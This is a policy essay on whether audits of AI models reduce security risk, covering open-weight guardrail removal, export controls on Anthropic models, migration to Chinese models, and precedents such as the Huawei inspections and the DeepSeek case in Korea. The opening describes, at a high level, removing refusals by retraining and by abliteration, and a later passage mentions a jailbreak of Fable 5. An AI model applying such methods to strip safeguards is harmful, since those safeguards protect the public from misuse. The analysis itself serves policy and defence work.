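Retraining can also remove protections. Someone with the weights can train the model on examples of obedient answers until it stops refusing. Another method, abliteration, identifies the pattern in a model's activations that accompanies a refusal and alters the weights to suppress it. Neither method requires the original training data or the developer's permission.

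Bot Mutiny reported that removing the guardrails from Z.ai's newest open-weight model cut its refusal rate for dangerous requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. The House committees put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing.

That cost may only have to be paid once, because the person who removes the refusals can upload the altered model, and anyone else can then download it for free without knowing how the method works. If 1,000 people used a copy that cost $4,000 to make, the cost would be $4 per user.

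CAISI warned that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well they resist jailbreaks. Britain's AISI reached a similar view. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* attributes the weakness to uncontrolled access to the models.

Refusals still stop people who use an ordinary hosted version, do not know about altered copies, or would give up after a first refusal. A hospital also benefits if its assistant refuses a dangerous request from an employee. An audit can therefore reasonably measure refusals, as long as the result describes the model as the hospital runs it. A good score gives very little information about what a criminal could do with the same weights.

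Even strong guardrails on closed models only delay the spread of dangerous skills. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking skills, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. An attacker who cannot get past the filters on a closed model may be able to download an open-weight model with similar skills within a year.

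### Removing dangerous skills before release

A developer can avoid part of this problem by never teaching the model the dangerous skill, because a user cannot get a model to use knowledge it lacks. Moonshot took this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company noticed the model's hacking skills growing as training continued. It traced them to security content in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

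Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. In its internal test, a model receives a program's source code, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw and the finished program. It has three attempts to gain the ability to run arbitrary code. The targets include the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%.

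The cuts therefore removed about a tenth of the successes. According to Constantin, the older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. Without the cuts, the new training would have added 57.2 percentage points to that figure, and the cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth.

Extra attempts could make up for the loss. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the uncut version would succeed in about 54% of single attempts and the released model in about 43%. The released model would solve about 94% of the tasks in five attempts, more than the uncut version solved in three. Some tasks are probably beyond the released model however often it tries, so the cuts may be more effective than this calculation suggests. But attempts are cheap, at about $42 for each successful attack in AISI's tests.

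The cuts also came late, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so whatever K3 had learned about hacking was already in the weights. Filtering from the start can work better, at least for biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion weights, and the models' other abilities did not suffer. Retraining on 300 million fragments of the missing material did not fully restore the dangerous knowledge, though the models could still use such information when a prompt included it.

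Hacking is harder to separate from useful work. A model that can find and repair a bug has most of the skills needed to exploit it, which probably explains why K3.1 Pro remained so capable. Removing more security material would also hurt defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review, and Hugging Face needed an open model in July to investigate the attack on its systems.

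Moonshot's stated aim was only that its open weights not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", AsiaOne reported, and it said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The original K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score, but the released version did not. The step therefore kept a stronger hacking model off the internet, but an attacker could download DeepSeek's model instead.

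An audit requirement could build on Moonshot's example. Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same comparison of a model with and without the dangerous material. An inspector could also test durability by retraining the released model on a small amount of security data and measuring how quickly its score returned to 90.5%. If the score recovered in an afternoon, removing the material would offer little more protection than a refusal. American law could require this of American developers before they publish weights, but Chinese developers would have to volunteer.

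For a deployer that obeys the law, the cheaper measures matter more. Airbnb can protect its guests by running Qwen on American servers, blocking unknown connections and letting the assistant see only one booking at a time. But a thief who wants to send those guests fraudulent payment requests can download the same model and run it without Airbnb's guardrails.

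## How users and attackers respond to requirements

A criminal who downloads an open-weight model avoids audit requirements without taking any extra steps. Ordinary companies can avoid them too, by replacing an American model with a foreign one that nobody has to audit. If the replacement is riskier, the requirement has created new risk, which is the last term in the formula for net reduction.

An audit requirement could drive customers away if it makes American models more expensive or leaves customers unsure whether they will still have access next month.

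The cost of audits is unlikely to drive many customers to foreign models. The most thorough audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cost several million dollars a year. If a developer with $500 million in revenue, the level at which the state laws start to treat it as large, spent $5 million on audits and passed on the whole cost, its prices would rise by about 1%. A $10 job would then cost $10.10. Chinese open models are 60% to 90% cheaper than the top American ones, according to an analyst quoted by Quartz (2026), so the same job would cost between $1 and $4 on one of them. Customers who have stayed with an American model despite that gap would probably not leave over a 1% increase.

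Losing access is a much better reason to leave, and in June 2026 it happened to every user of Anthropic's two most powerful models.

### The June 12 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees and people living in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

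Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5 that essentially involved asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It replied that other public models could do the same. Before the launch, American and British government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. According to a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models.

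The department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. These letters usually cover sales to particular customers, such as Chinese firms that buy chipmaking equipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the Commerce Department's directive: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Neither clearly covers a worldwide ban on using a hosted model. The department had said in opinions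 from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the department's controls to remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued. The head of the department's export control bureau told a House committee that the directive had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

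On June 26 the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the remaining controls, 18 days after imposing them. Users regained access to Fable 5 on July 3, according to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of where their traffic went while the model was unavailable.

The directive was an export control, so it is only indirect evidence about audits. But government evaluators had examined Fable 5 before its release and customers still lost access, which shows that testing alone doesn't make access dependable. An audit regime would create the same uncertainty if officials could disregard a passing result. If passing guaranteed access until new evidence met a published standard for withdrawing it, the regime could make American models more dependable than they were in June.

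### Where the traffic went

The best available data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between hundreds of models. It counts traffic in tokens, the fragments of text that models process and customers pay for. The table groups the weekly shares reported in *Quantitative Analysis*.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
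| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost, but the figures support this poorly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after the directive, and a strong model at a tenth of Fable 5's price would have attracted customers even without the directive. Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points after the week of the launch, while the four other Chinese developers together lost 8.5, so GLM may well have drawn more users from its Chinese rivals than from Anthropic. The combined share of the five Chinese developers fell slightly.

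The zeros for Z.ai are also doubtful. According to daily figures in the same study, the older GLM-5.1 handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of the total. Counting it would make the Chinese developers' combined decline a little larger.

Anthropic's own traffic rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before the launch to 5.95 trillion in the week of the launch, and was still 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, when Fable 5 was no longer available. Many customers presumably went back to older Claude models, which the directive did not affect. The research firm Forrester judged that Anthropic's direct losses were limited because Fable 5 had been available for only 72 hours. A withdrawal after a year, when companies had built products on the model, would leave far more people looking for a replacement.

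### The senators' letter and the price gap

On August 3, 2026, five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand sent the administration the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). They argued that customers who cannot predict whether an American model will remain available "will plan around that uncertainty", and that some will adopt Chinese models instead. As evidence, they cited the share price of a Chinese laboratory on an American trade blacklist, which roughly doubled after the suspension. But a share price reflects what investors expect customers to do, and the release of GLM-5.2 in the same period may also have contributed to the rise.

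They also cited Hugging Face's switch to a Chinese model after the July attack. This is a clearer case of substitution, since an American model's guardrail directly caused it. But Hugging Face was a defender using the model on its own machines, and the switch probably did little harm.

The senators wanted Congress to set public standards for restricting a model. They asked officials what remedies and appeals were open to affected companies, and whether the government's actions so far could encourage the adoption of Chinese models. They did not ask for fewer checks. Their complaint is a good argument against sudden, secret intervention, but it counts against audits only if the audits are also sudden and secret.

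Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the senators put too much weight on policy. "Cost and fine-tunability are the drivers of Chinese AI adoption," he told Gioino (2026) in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. A company can download a Chinese model's weights and adapt them to its purpose, which may suit it better than paying top prices for a closed model it does not need. Bresnick agreed that the administration's unpredictability makes the problem worse.

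The timing supports Bresnick. According to Quartz, American companies on OpenRouter sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models in every week from February 8, four months before the directive. The share was 4.5% in the first half of 2025. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and that its chief executive said the switch saves millions.

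By July, Chinese models' share had reached roughly 60%, according to Bloomberg figures in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). Quartz had reported an earlier peak of 46%, so the directive may have contributed to a further rise. But GLM-5.2 was new and gaining users quickly, which may also explain the increase, and the two figures may not count exactly the same traffic.

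Token counts also exaggerate how much business has moved. If Chinese models handle 60% of the tokens and each token costs 60% to 90% less, they account for 13% to 38% of spending. Some of them also use more tokens for the same work. *Quantitative Analysis* reports about 42,000 tokens for GLM-5.2, compared with 16,000 for GPT-5.5.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because they want to compare models and switch between them. Ramp, which tracks business spending, found a much smaller change. Of its customers that spend money on AI, 6.1% paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models in July, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated.

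### How DoorDash divides its work

Companies can use models from different countries for different tasks. DoorDash's leaders plan to keep their most sensitive and proprietary tasks with an American provider and use much cheaper Chinese open-weight models for routine analysis, according to Gioino. Bresnick expects more large companies to do this.

Such a division matters for the risk that substitution adds. When work moves from one model to another, the added risk depends on how much harm that work could cause and on how much riskier the new model is:

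**added risk = share of potential harm in the work that moves × (risk of the new model ÷ risk of the old one − 1)**

Suppose a requirement pushes 30% of a company's work to a model that is twice as risky. If that work is as sensitive as the rest, the added risk is 0.30 × (2 − 1) = 0.30. If it is routine and accounts for only 5% of the potential harm, the added risk is 0.05. In the invented example from the start, audits prevent 24% of the harm before counting substitution. The requirement would then increase total harm by 6% in the first case and reduce it by 19% in the second.

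How users reach the new model also affects the risk. Many Americans use Chinese models through hosting companies such as Featherless and OpenRouter so that their data stays in the United States, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). As with Airbnb's use of Qwen, this limits data exposure more than it limits the other risks. Bresnick worries more about cash-strapped startups that put sensitive data into foreign models with less scrutiny.

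Price would have led DoorDash to divide its work this way even without an audit requirement, so the choice is not an effect of regulation. Such choices still reduce audit coverage if the law requires audits only of American models. A requirement on deployers, such as a rule that any agent with access to customer records must have narrow permissions, would avoid this problem because it would apply whichever model DoorDash used.

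### Attackers and the shrinking lag

Attackers don't submit to audits, but guardrails on the best closed models can still delay them until an open-weight model of similar ability is released. UK AISI estimates this delay by pairing an open model with the closed model whose results it matches, then counting the months between their releases.

AISI's July 2026 estimate that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten, came from two comparisons. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February on short hacking tasks, but it matched only Opus 4.5 from the previous November on simulated networks. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it used few networks. It also warned that the estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would soon repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5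 had made in April.

Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in December's tests. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag was four or five months. UK AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Attackers still gained a good deal, because the freely available capabilities were much greater than before. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects that open-weight models will probably match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

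The lag behind a particular American model can be even shorter if a competitor catches up. Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview with restricted access to give defenders a head start. A month later, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated corporate attack in two of ten runs, compared with three for Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 is also closed, so OpenAI could still filter requests. But restricting one company's model protects very little if its competitors' models aren't restricted.

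American guardrails may lengthen the lag by keeping hacking answers out of models distilled from American ones, which is how The Decoder explained Kimi K3's weakness. If so, auditing the filters on closed models would slow the spread of attack skills abroad. But the effect can't have been large for long, because K3's successor caught up with Mythos 5 within a few months.

Price gives attackers another reason to use open models. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could make about 11 attempts with Opus or 840 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro is considerably worse at hacking, but that matters less to an attacker searching hundreds of companies for the most careless one.

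### What British officials have seen

Criminals already appear to work this way. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining ready-made hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The framework drawing the most attention was Artex, which South Korean officials connect with the bank attacks.

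In an earlier forecast for the years to 2027, the NCSC considered it almost certain that most threat groups would use or repurpose commercial and open-source models instead of developing their own.

The NCSC's November warning does not show that guardrails or audits drove attackers to open models. The agency gave no figures for which models attackers had used before, and low prices would explain the choice equally well. It also mentioned illegal resellers, so some attackers evidently still pay for access to closed models. An auditor could check how well an American developer detects resold accounts, so a requirement can make such access harder to get, even though it cannot affect a downloaded copy of DeepSeek.

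### How much the delay is worth

Supporters of audits can accept this and still argue that a delay of several months is valuable, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. The delay exists because the leading developers are ahead and keep their weights private, not because of audits. But without working guardrails, attackers could use the closed models immediately, and an audit can check those guardrails.

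Defenders seem to be using the time to find and fix vulnerabilities. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which officials used frontier models to search public government code for unknown vulnerabilities. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the head of the NCSC said in early November that the Linux project had repaired more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, and that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

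A fix protects only the organisations that install it, so the value of a delay before attackers catch up depends on how fast organisations act. Suppose that every month, 10% of the organisations still exposed to a flaw install the fix. After four months 34% are protected, after seven months 52%, and after ten months 65%. At this hypothetical rate, the shortening of the lag from 6–10 months to 4–7 months would have left many more organisations exposed when attackers caught up.

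The Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, thinks defenders should not count on the delay. It noted that researchers had reproduced many of Mythos's discoveries with cheap open-weight models, and warned that assuming a lag of many months "is no longer safe", according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. The warning is reasonable for planning, since a careful company prepares for the fastest attacker, but the delay is still useful because many attackers are neither fast nor skilled.

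Badly designed rules can also waste the defenders' time. For two weeks, the June directive kept Mythos 5 from organisations that protect critical infrastructure, which used up roughly a tenth of a four-month lead.

Supporters also argue that requirements protect the organisations that comply, whatever model the attacker uses. The NCSC's findings mostly support this. The attackers it observed exploited no new weaknesses, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. A hospital that patches its software and limits what its AI agents can open is safer from attackers, whether they use Kimi or Claude. But this protection comes from securing the hospital's systems, and an audit of its AI model alone would miss most of it.

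Protecting the hospital probably prevents some harm outright, because an attacker with cheap automated tools can try both the hospital and an unaudited clinic anyway. A human criminal with limited time might still concentrate on the clinic after failing at the hospital, which could cancel the benefit.

### Measuring substitution

A rise in the use of Chinese models after a new requirement would not show that the requirement caused it, because use was already rising. Researchers would need to compare users whom the requirement affects with similar users whom it does not:

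**substitution = change among affected users − change among unaffected users**

OpenRouter could try this for June 2026 by using its own records to compare accounts that used Fable 5 during its first three days with accounts that used only older Claude models. If the Chinese share rose from 30% to 42% in the first group and from 30% to 38% in the second, the withdrawal would account for about four percentage points. The comparison would still be imperfect because people who try a model in its first three days are probably quicker to try its competitors too.

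Comparing states would work less well. New York's requirements apply to developers that sell the same models nationwide, so the requirements would affect firms in Ohio and New York in much the same way.

Researchers would also need to know what kind of work moved and where the new model runs. A million tokens of routine summaries processed in Virginia pose a different risk from a million tokens of source code sent to Hangzhou. Companies could report this in broad categories, along with their reasons for switching, so that researchers could distinguish moves made for price from those made to avoid an audit.

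Existing government data are much cruder. CAISI has measured adoption by counting downloads from Hugging Face. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek-R1 had at the same stage. But a single download can serve a million customers or never be used. Hidden base models cause further errors. Somebody who chose Cursor's Composer 2 in March would have counted as a customer of an American model, even though its base model was foreign.

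The most useful records on attackers would come from investigations of break-ins. Investigators could note which models the attacker used and whether access came from a download, an ordinary account or an illegal reseller. CrowdStrike recovered some of this information for the South Korean attacks, but one case cannot show a trend. With several hundred cases, researchers could check whether attackers' use of open models rises after American developers tighten their guardrails. For example, they could compare cases from before and after December 8, 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would block all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption.

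## What earlier inspections of foreign technology achieved

No government has required audits of AI models for long enough to show whether the audits reduce security risks. Illinois, the only American state with such a requirement, will not enforce it until 2028. But governments have inspected other technology for years. Britain examined Huawei's network equipment, the United States inspected Chinese accounting firms, and South Korea investigated DeepSeek's chatbot. American agencies also asked their software suppliers, foreign and domestic, to declare that they developed their software securely. Only the Korean case involved an AI service, but all four show how suppliers behave when a government wants to check their work.

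### Huawei's source code

In November 2010, the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. The centre examined the equipment Huawei sold to British phone and internet companies. Huawei owned the centre through a subsidiary and agreed its annual budget. But the staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. A board under the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supervised the work.

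The British government had power over Huawei because the company wanted to stay in the British market. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, officials allowed Huawei's equipment in the country's networks only under a risk plan approved by the National Cyber Security Centre, and HCSEC's work was part of that plan.

In return, inspectors got the source code, the instructions that Huawei's programmers had written. A program called a compiler turns source code into a binary, which the network equipment runs and which people can hardly read. If the same source code does not produce the same binary every time, an inspector cannot tell whether a phone company's copy contains anything that was not in the source code. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* reports that in 2018, eight years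 after the centre opened, the NCSC wanted every Huawei product in Britain to have a repeatable build, so that the centre could routinely show that the binary matched the source code. During 2020, Huawei met the standard for eight product builds and promised to meet it from that December for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain.

The HCSEC Oversight Board became less confident over the years. Its 2016 Annual Report concluded that the centre had provided assurance that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". In its 2018 Annual Report, the board said it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage those risks in the long term. It repeated that verdict in 2019 after finding further faults in Huawei's engineering, but it did not blame the faults on the Chinese state, according to Li and Soo in *UK chides Huawei equipment security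 flaws*. Converge Digest reported that in 2020 the board described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, and said it had seen nothing to give it confidence in Huawei's plan to improve its engineering.

Huawei's products may have become worse between 2016 and 2020, or the inspectors may have learned where to look for flaws. Either way, a buyer who relied on the favourable 2016 verdict would have trusted the equipment too much.

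Huawei repaired the individual faults that inspectors showed it. In 2020 it fixed every vulnerability the centre reported and rewrote some of the code behind a set of critical flaws found in 2019. It also began replacing an outdated operating system on a very large number of circuit boards. Huawei and the phone companies updated or replaced 17% of the boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% in 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life, leaving 25% still to be dealt with.

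The HCSEC Oversight Board found "no overall improvement over the course of 2020" in Huawei's underlying engineering towards the quality the NCSC expected. The inspectors could give Huawei a list of bugs, but correcting the habits that produced them would have meant changing how thousands of people worked in Huawei's engineering organisation in China.

The centre also depended on Huawei in small ways. In 2020, the hardware for six of its nine requests arrived late, though the board judged that this did no harm. A contract dispute that year limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine, and the board objected strongly.

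American sanctions then undermined the arrangement. In January 2020 the British government still planned to manage the risk from Huawei through measures that included the centre. In May the United States tightened its controls on foreign-made products that rely on American technology. The NCSC feared that neither it nor the centre could now provide enough assurance about some Huawei products, and in July it advised phone companies to stop buying them. The government announced that it would have Huawei's equipment removed from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. By the official account, it acted because of this loss of assurance, not because inspectors had caught Huawei spying, though American pressure on Britain probably mattered as well.

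Part of this experience applies to AI. Proving that the inspected product is the one in use is much easier with an open-weight model, since CAISI can test the same file that a company runs, and a signature can confirm the match. But Huawei's inspectors could, at least in principle, read source code to learn what the equipment would do, and nobody can read a model's weights that way. The nearest equivalent to source code is the training data, but training on it again would not normally reproduce the same weights. Customers of a hosted service cannot see which weights the developer is currently running, so it is again hard to prove that the inspected model is the one in use.

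Britain's effort also required many skilled people. The centre had 39 staff for a single supplier, and they completed 24 product evaluations in 2020, though lockdowns may have reduced that number. By comparison, DoorDash alone had deployed 25 Chinese model families.

### Chinese accounting firms and the threat of delisting

Britain had access from the start but struggled to get lasting corrections, whereas American financial regulators spent years without full access. Many Chinese companies sell shares in New York, and accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong audit their accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American body that Brundage and colleagues took as a model for supervising AI auditors, is supposed to inspect those firms, but the Chinese authorities withheld some of what it asked for.

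In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required a company's shares to stop trading on American exchanges if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the period to two years.

The threat worked quickly, and in 2022 the PCAOB reached a deal that gave it access to audit records in mainland China for the first time, according to the South China Morning Post's *US accounting regulator finds ‘unacceptable rate’ of shortcomings in mainland China audits*. Inspectors started work the following month, CPA Practice Advisor (2023) reported. They examined eight audits, four by KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and four by PwC in Hong Kong. These included the kinds of audit that Chinese officials had previously withheld, such as those of large state-owned enterprises.

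The PCAOB credited the law for this access. The timing supports that claim, even though a regulator has reasons to flatter the legislature. China had long refused full access, then granted it within two years of the act, and no other explanation fits as well. Chinese companies stood to lose their American investors, and the Chinese government evidently cared more about that than about keeping the records secret.

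All four of the KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four PwC audits had serious deficiencies, meaning that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. The accounts may still have been correct. These deficiency rates were far higher than those of most large US firms in the same inspection year. Brasseur (2024) reported US rates of 9.3% for PwC, 17% for Deloitte and 46.3% for EY, and a later article by Brasseur gave 29.6% for KPMG.

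Eight audits are too few for a precise comparison. Even if they had been a random sample, the true deficiency rate could have been as low as 47%, about the same as EY's in the United States. The PCAOB also deliberately included audits that China had kept closed to inspectors, so the sample was not random. It said the results resembled those of first inspections in other countries, so they are better evidence that firms do worse when they have never been inspected than that Chinese accountants are unusually careless.

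The PCAOB can also act on its findings by imposing fines or barring people from future audits, and it gives firms a year to repair weaknesses in their quality controls before it publishes them. The first year's results could not show whether these measures improved the firms' work, but inspectors had begun a second round by May 2023. The PCAOB expected to have covered firms with 99% of the relevant market by the end of that year, up from 40%.

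The most useful lesson for AI is that Congress put pressure on the audited companies, because the PCAOB had little hold over their accountants in China. The companies needed both the accountants' signatures and a New York listing. A similar law for AI could make Alibaba's American listing depend on access to Qwen's training records. Alibaba would have to take that seriously, but a developer without American shares could ignore it. The Chinese government might also resist opening a leading AI model's training records more stubbornly than it resisted opening accountants' files, though it did eventually open the files on state-owned companies.

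Accounting is an old profession with detailed standards and regular inspections, yet EY lacked enough evidence in almost half of the American audits that the PCAOB reviewed. AI auditing has no settled standards and only a handful of experienced firms. If an audit requirement allowed AI auditors to issue certificates without being inspected themselves, many of those certificates would probably be based on little evidence.

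### DeepSeek in South Korea

South Korea's investigation of DeepSeek is the closest precedent because it dealt with a Chinese AI developer. It also covered data exposure, which CAISI's tests barely address. DeepSeek launched its chatbot in South Korea on January 15, 2025, with a privacy policy in Chinese and English only. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) wrote to the company within weeks. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of how regulators worldwide dealt with the company, reports that DeepSeek admitted on January 31 that it had not taken Korean privacy law into account.

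On February 15, DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean app stores. This stopped new downloads, but people who already had the app could keep using it. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*, a PIPC official stressed that DeepSeek had suspended the downloads voluntarily. That somewhat overstates how voluntary the step was, because the PIPC had recommended it and had an investigation open.

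The PIPC investigated DeepSeek's app without needing the model's weights. Its investigators noticed that the app was silently contacting servers belonging to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. DeepSeek then handed over documents about its foreign data transfers, a PIPC official said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

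In April the PIPC announced that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to Volcano, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. According to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), DeepSeek replied that it used Volcano to improve security and the user experience, and that Volcano was legally separate from ByteDance's other operations. The PIPC considered it unnecessary to send the prompts.

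These findings confirm part of the worry about hosted Chinese services, because what users wrote was sent to companies they had not heard of. But the PIPC did not report that Chinese officials had obtained any of the data, so the fear of state access is still based on what the law allows.

DeepSeek made most of its corrections before the investigation ended. In March it let users opt out of having their prompts used for training, and it submitted a privacy policy in Korean. It introduced age checks because it claimed not to serve children under 14 but had never asked users their age. It also removed a statement that it collected users' typing patterns and rhythms, saying it had drafted the statement early and had never collected such data.

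According to most accounts, DeepSeek blocked new transfers of prompts to Volcano on April 10, although Asia Business Daily gives the date as March 10. If April is right, existing users' prompts could have kept reaching Volcano for almost eight weeks after the app was removed from stores, because suspending downloads does not protect people who already use the service.

DeepSeek returned to the app stores on April 28, about ten weeks after it left. The company had only partly accepted the PIPC's recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The PIPC had told it to delete the prompts sent to Volcano, but on the day the app returned, an official said the PIPC had not yet verified the deletion. DeepSeek had 60 days to report on its compliance, and the PIPC planned at least two follow-up checks. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal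 Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded in November 2025.

Deletion is hard for any foreign regulator to check. Investigators in Seoul can tell from a phone's network traffic that DeepSeek's app no longer contacts Volcano, but not whether DeepSeek's servers forward the same text later or whether Volcano kept a copy. To find out, they have to trust documents from the company under investigation or get access to data centres in China.

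The improvements have lasted, but imperfectly. In September 2026 the PIPC announced the results of a check on companies whose privacy policies it had rated poorly the year before. DeepSeek had answered Korean users' privacy questions in Chinese, Tesla's Korean subsidiary had answered in English, and the Korean AI company Wrtn had not answered at all, according to NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026). OpenAI's local representative told callers to send an email, and nobody replied to the emails. By this modest standard, DeepSeek did no worse than its American and Korean competitors.

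The investigation covered a hosted service and its paperwork. It did not test whether attackers could hijack the model or whether the model wrote insecure code, and the resulting corrections do not affect anyone who runs DeepSeek's published weights.

### The same company in Europe

DeepSeek behaved differently in Europe. When Italy's data protection authority asked about its practices in January 2025, the company replied that it had not entered the Italian market and that EU privacy law did not apply to it. The authority banned DeepSeek from processing Italians' data two days after sending the questions, and the ban was still in force a year later.

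In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to comply with EU law or withdraw its apps from German stores. DeepSeek did neither. The commissioner then reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, but neither company removed it. Korean users had received an option to keep their prompts out of training in March 2025, but European users still lacked it at the start of 2026.

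Christakis and Raj suggest three reasons for the difference. The PIPC had a record of severe penalties, including an order to destroy an AI model in a case about the payment service Kakao Pay. South Korea also had stricter rules about local representatives, which gave it someone to hold responsible. And DeepSeek may have valued the Korean market more than any single European country's.

The third reason is the weakest. DeepSeek has not explained its choices, and the EU is a far larger market than South Korea. The regulators' methods also differed, as Italy imposed a ban within two days while the PIPC spent almost three months working with the company. DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when more than a dozen regulators contacted it, so it may have answered the most approachable one first.

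Greece did get a quick result from DeepSeek. On May 21, 2025, it ordered the company to appoint a representative in the EU, and DeepSeek did so a week later. That order was easy to follow, and anyone could check whether DeepSeek had complied, whereas Berlin's demand could have required the company to change where it stored and processed its users' data.

### Software suppliers who signed a form

The American government tried a much lighter check on the companies that sell it software. An executive order of May 2021 told the budget office to let agencies use software only from suppliers that attest to secure development practices. Suppliers had to sign a statement about these practices, but agencies got no routine access to their code or engineers.

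This requirement had force because few software companies can ignore federal spending. But a supplier could keep its contracts by signing the form, whether or not it followed the practices described. In January 2025, President Biden acknowledged in a second order that some suppliers had committed to good practices but still left well-known, exploitable flaws in their software (Federal Register, 2025). The order gave no figures, so it is unclear how many suppliers were involved.

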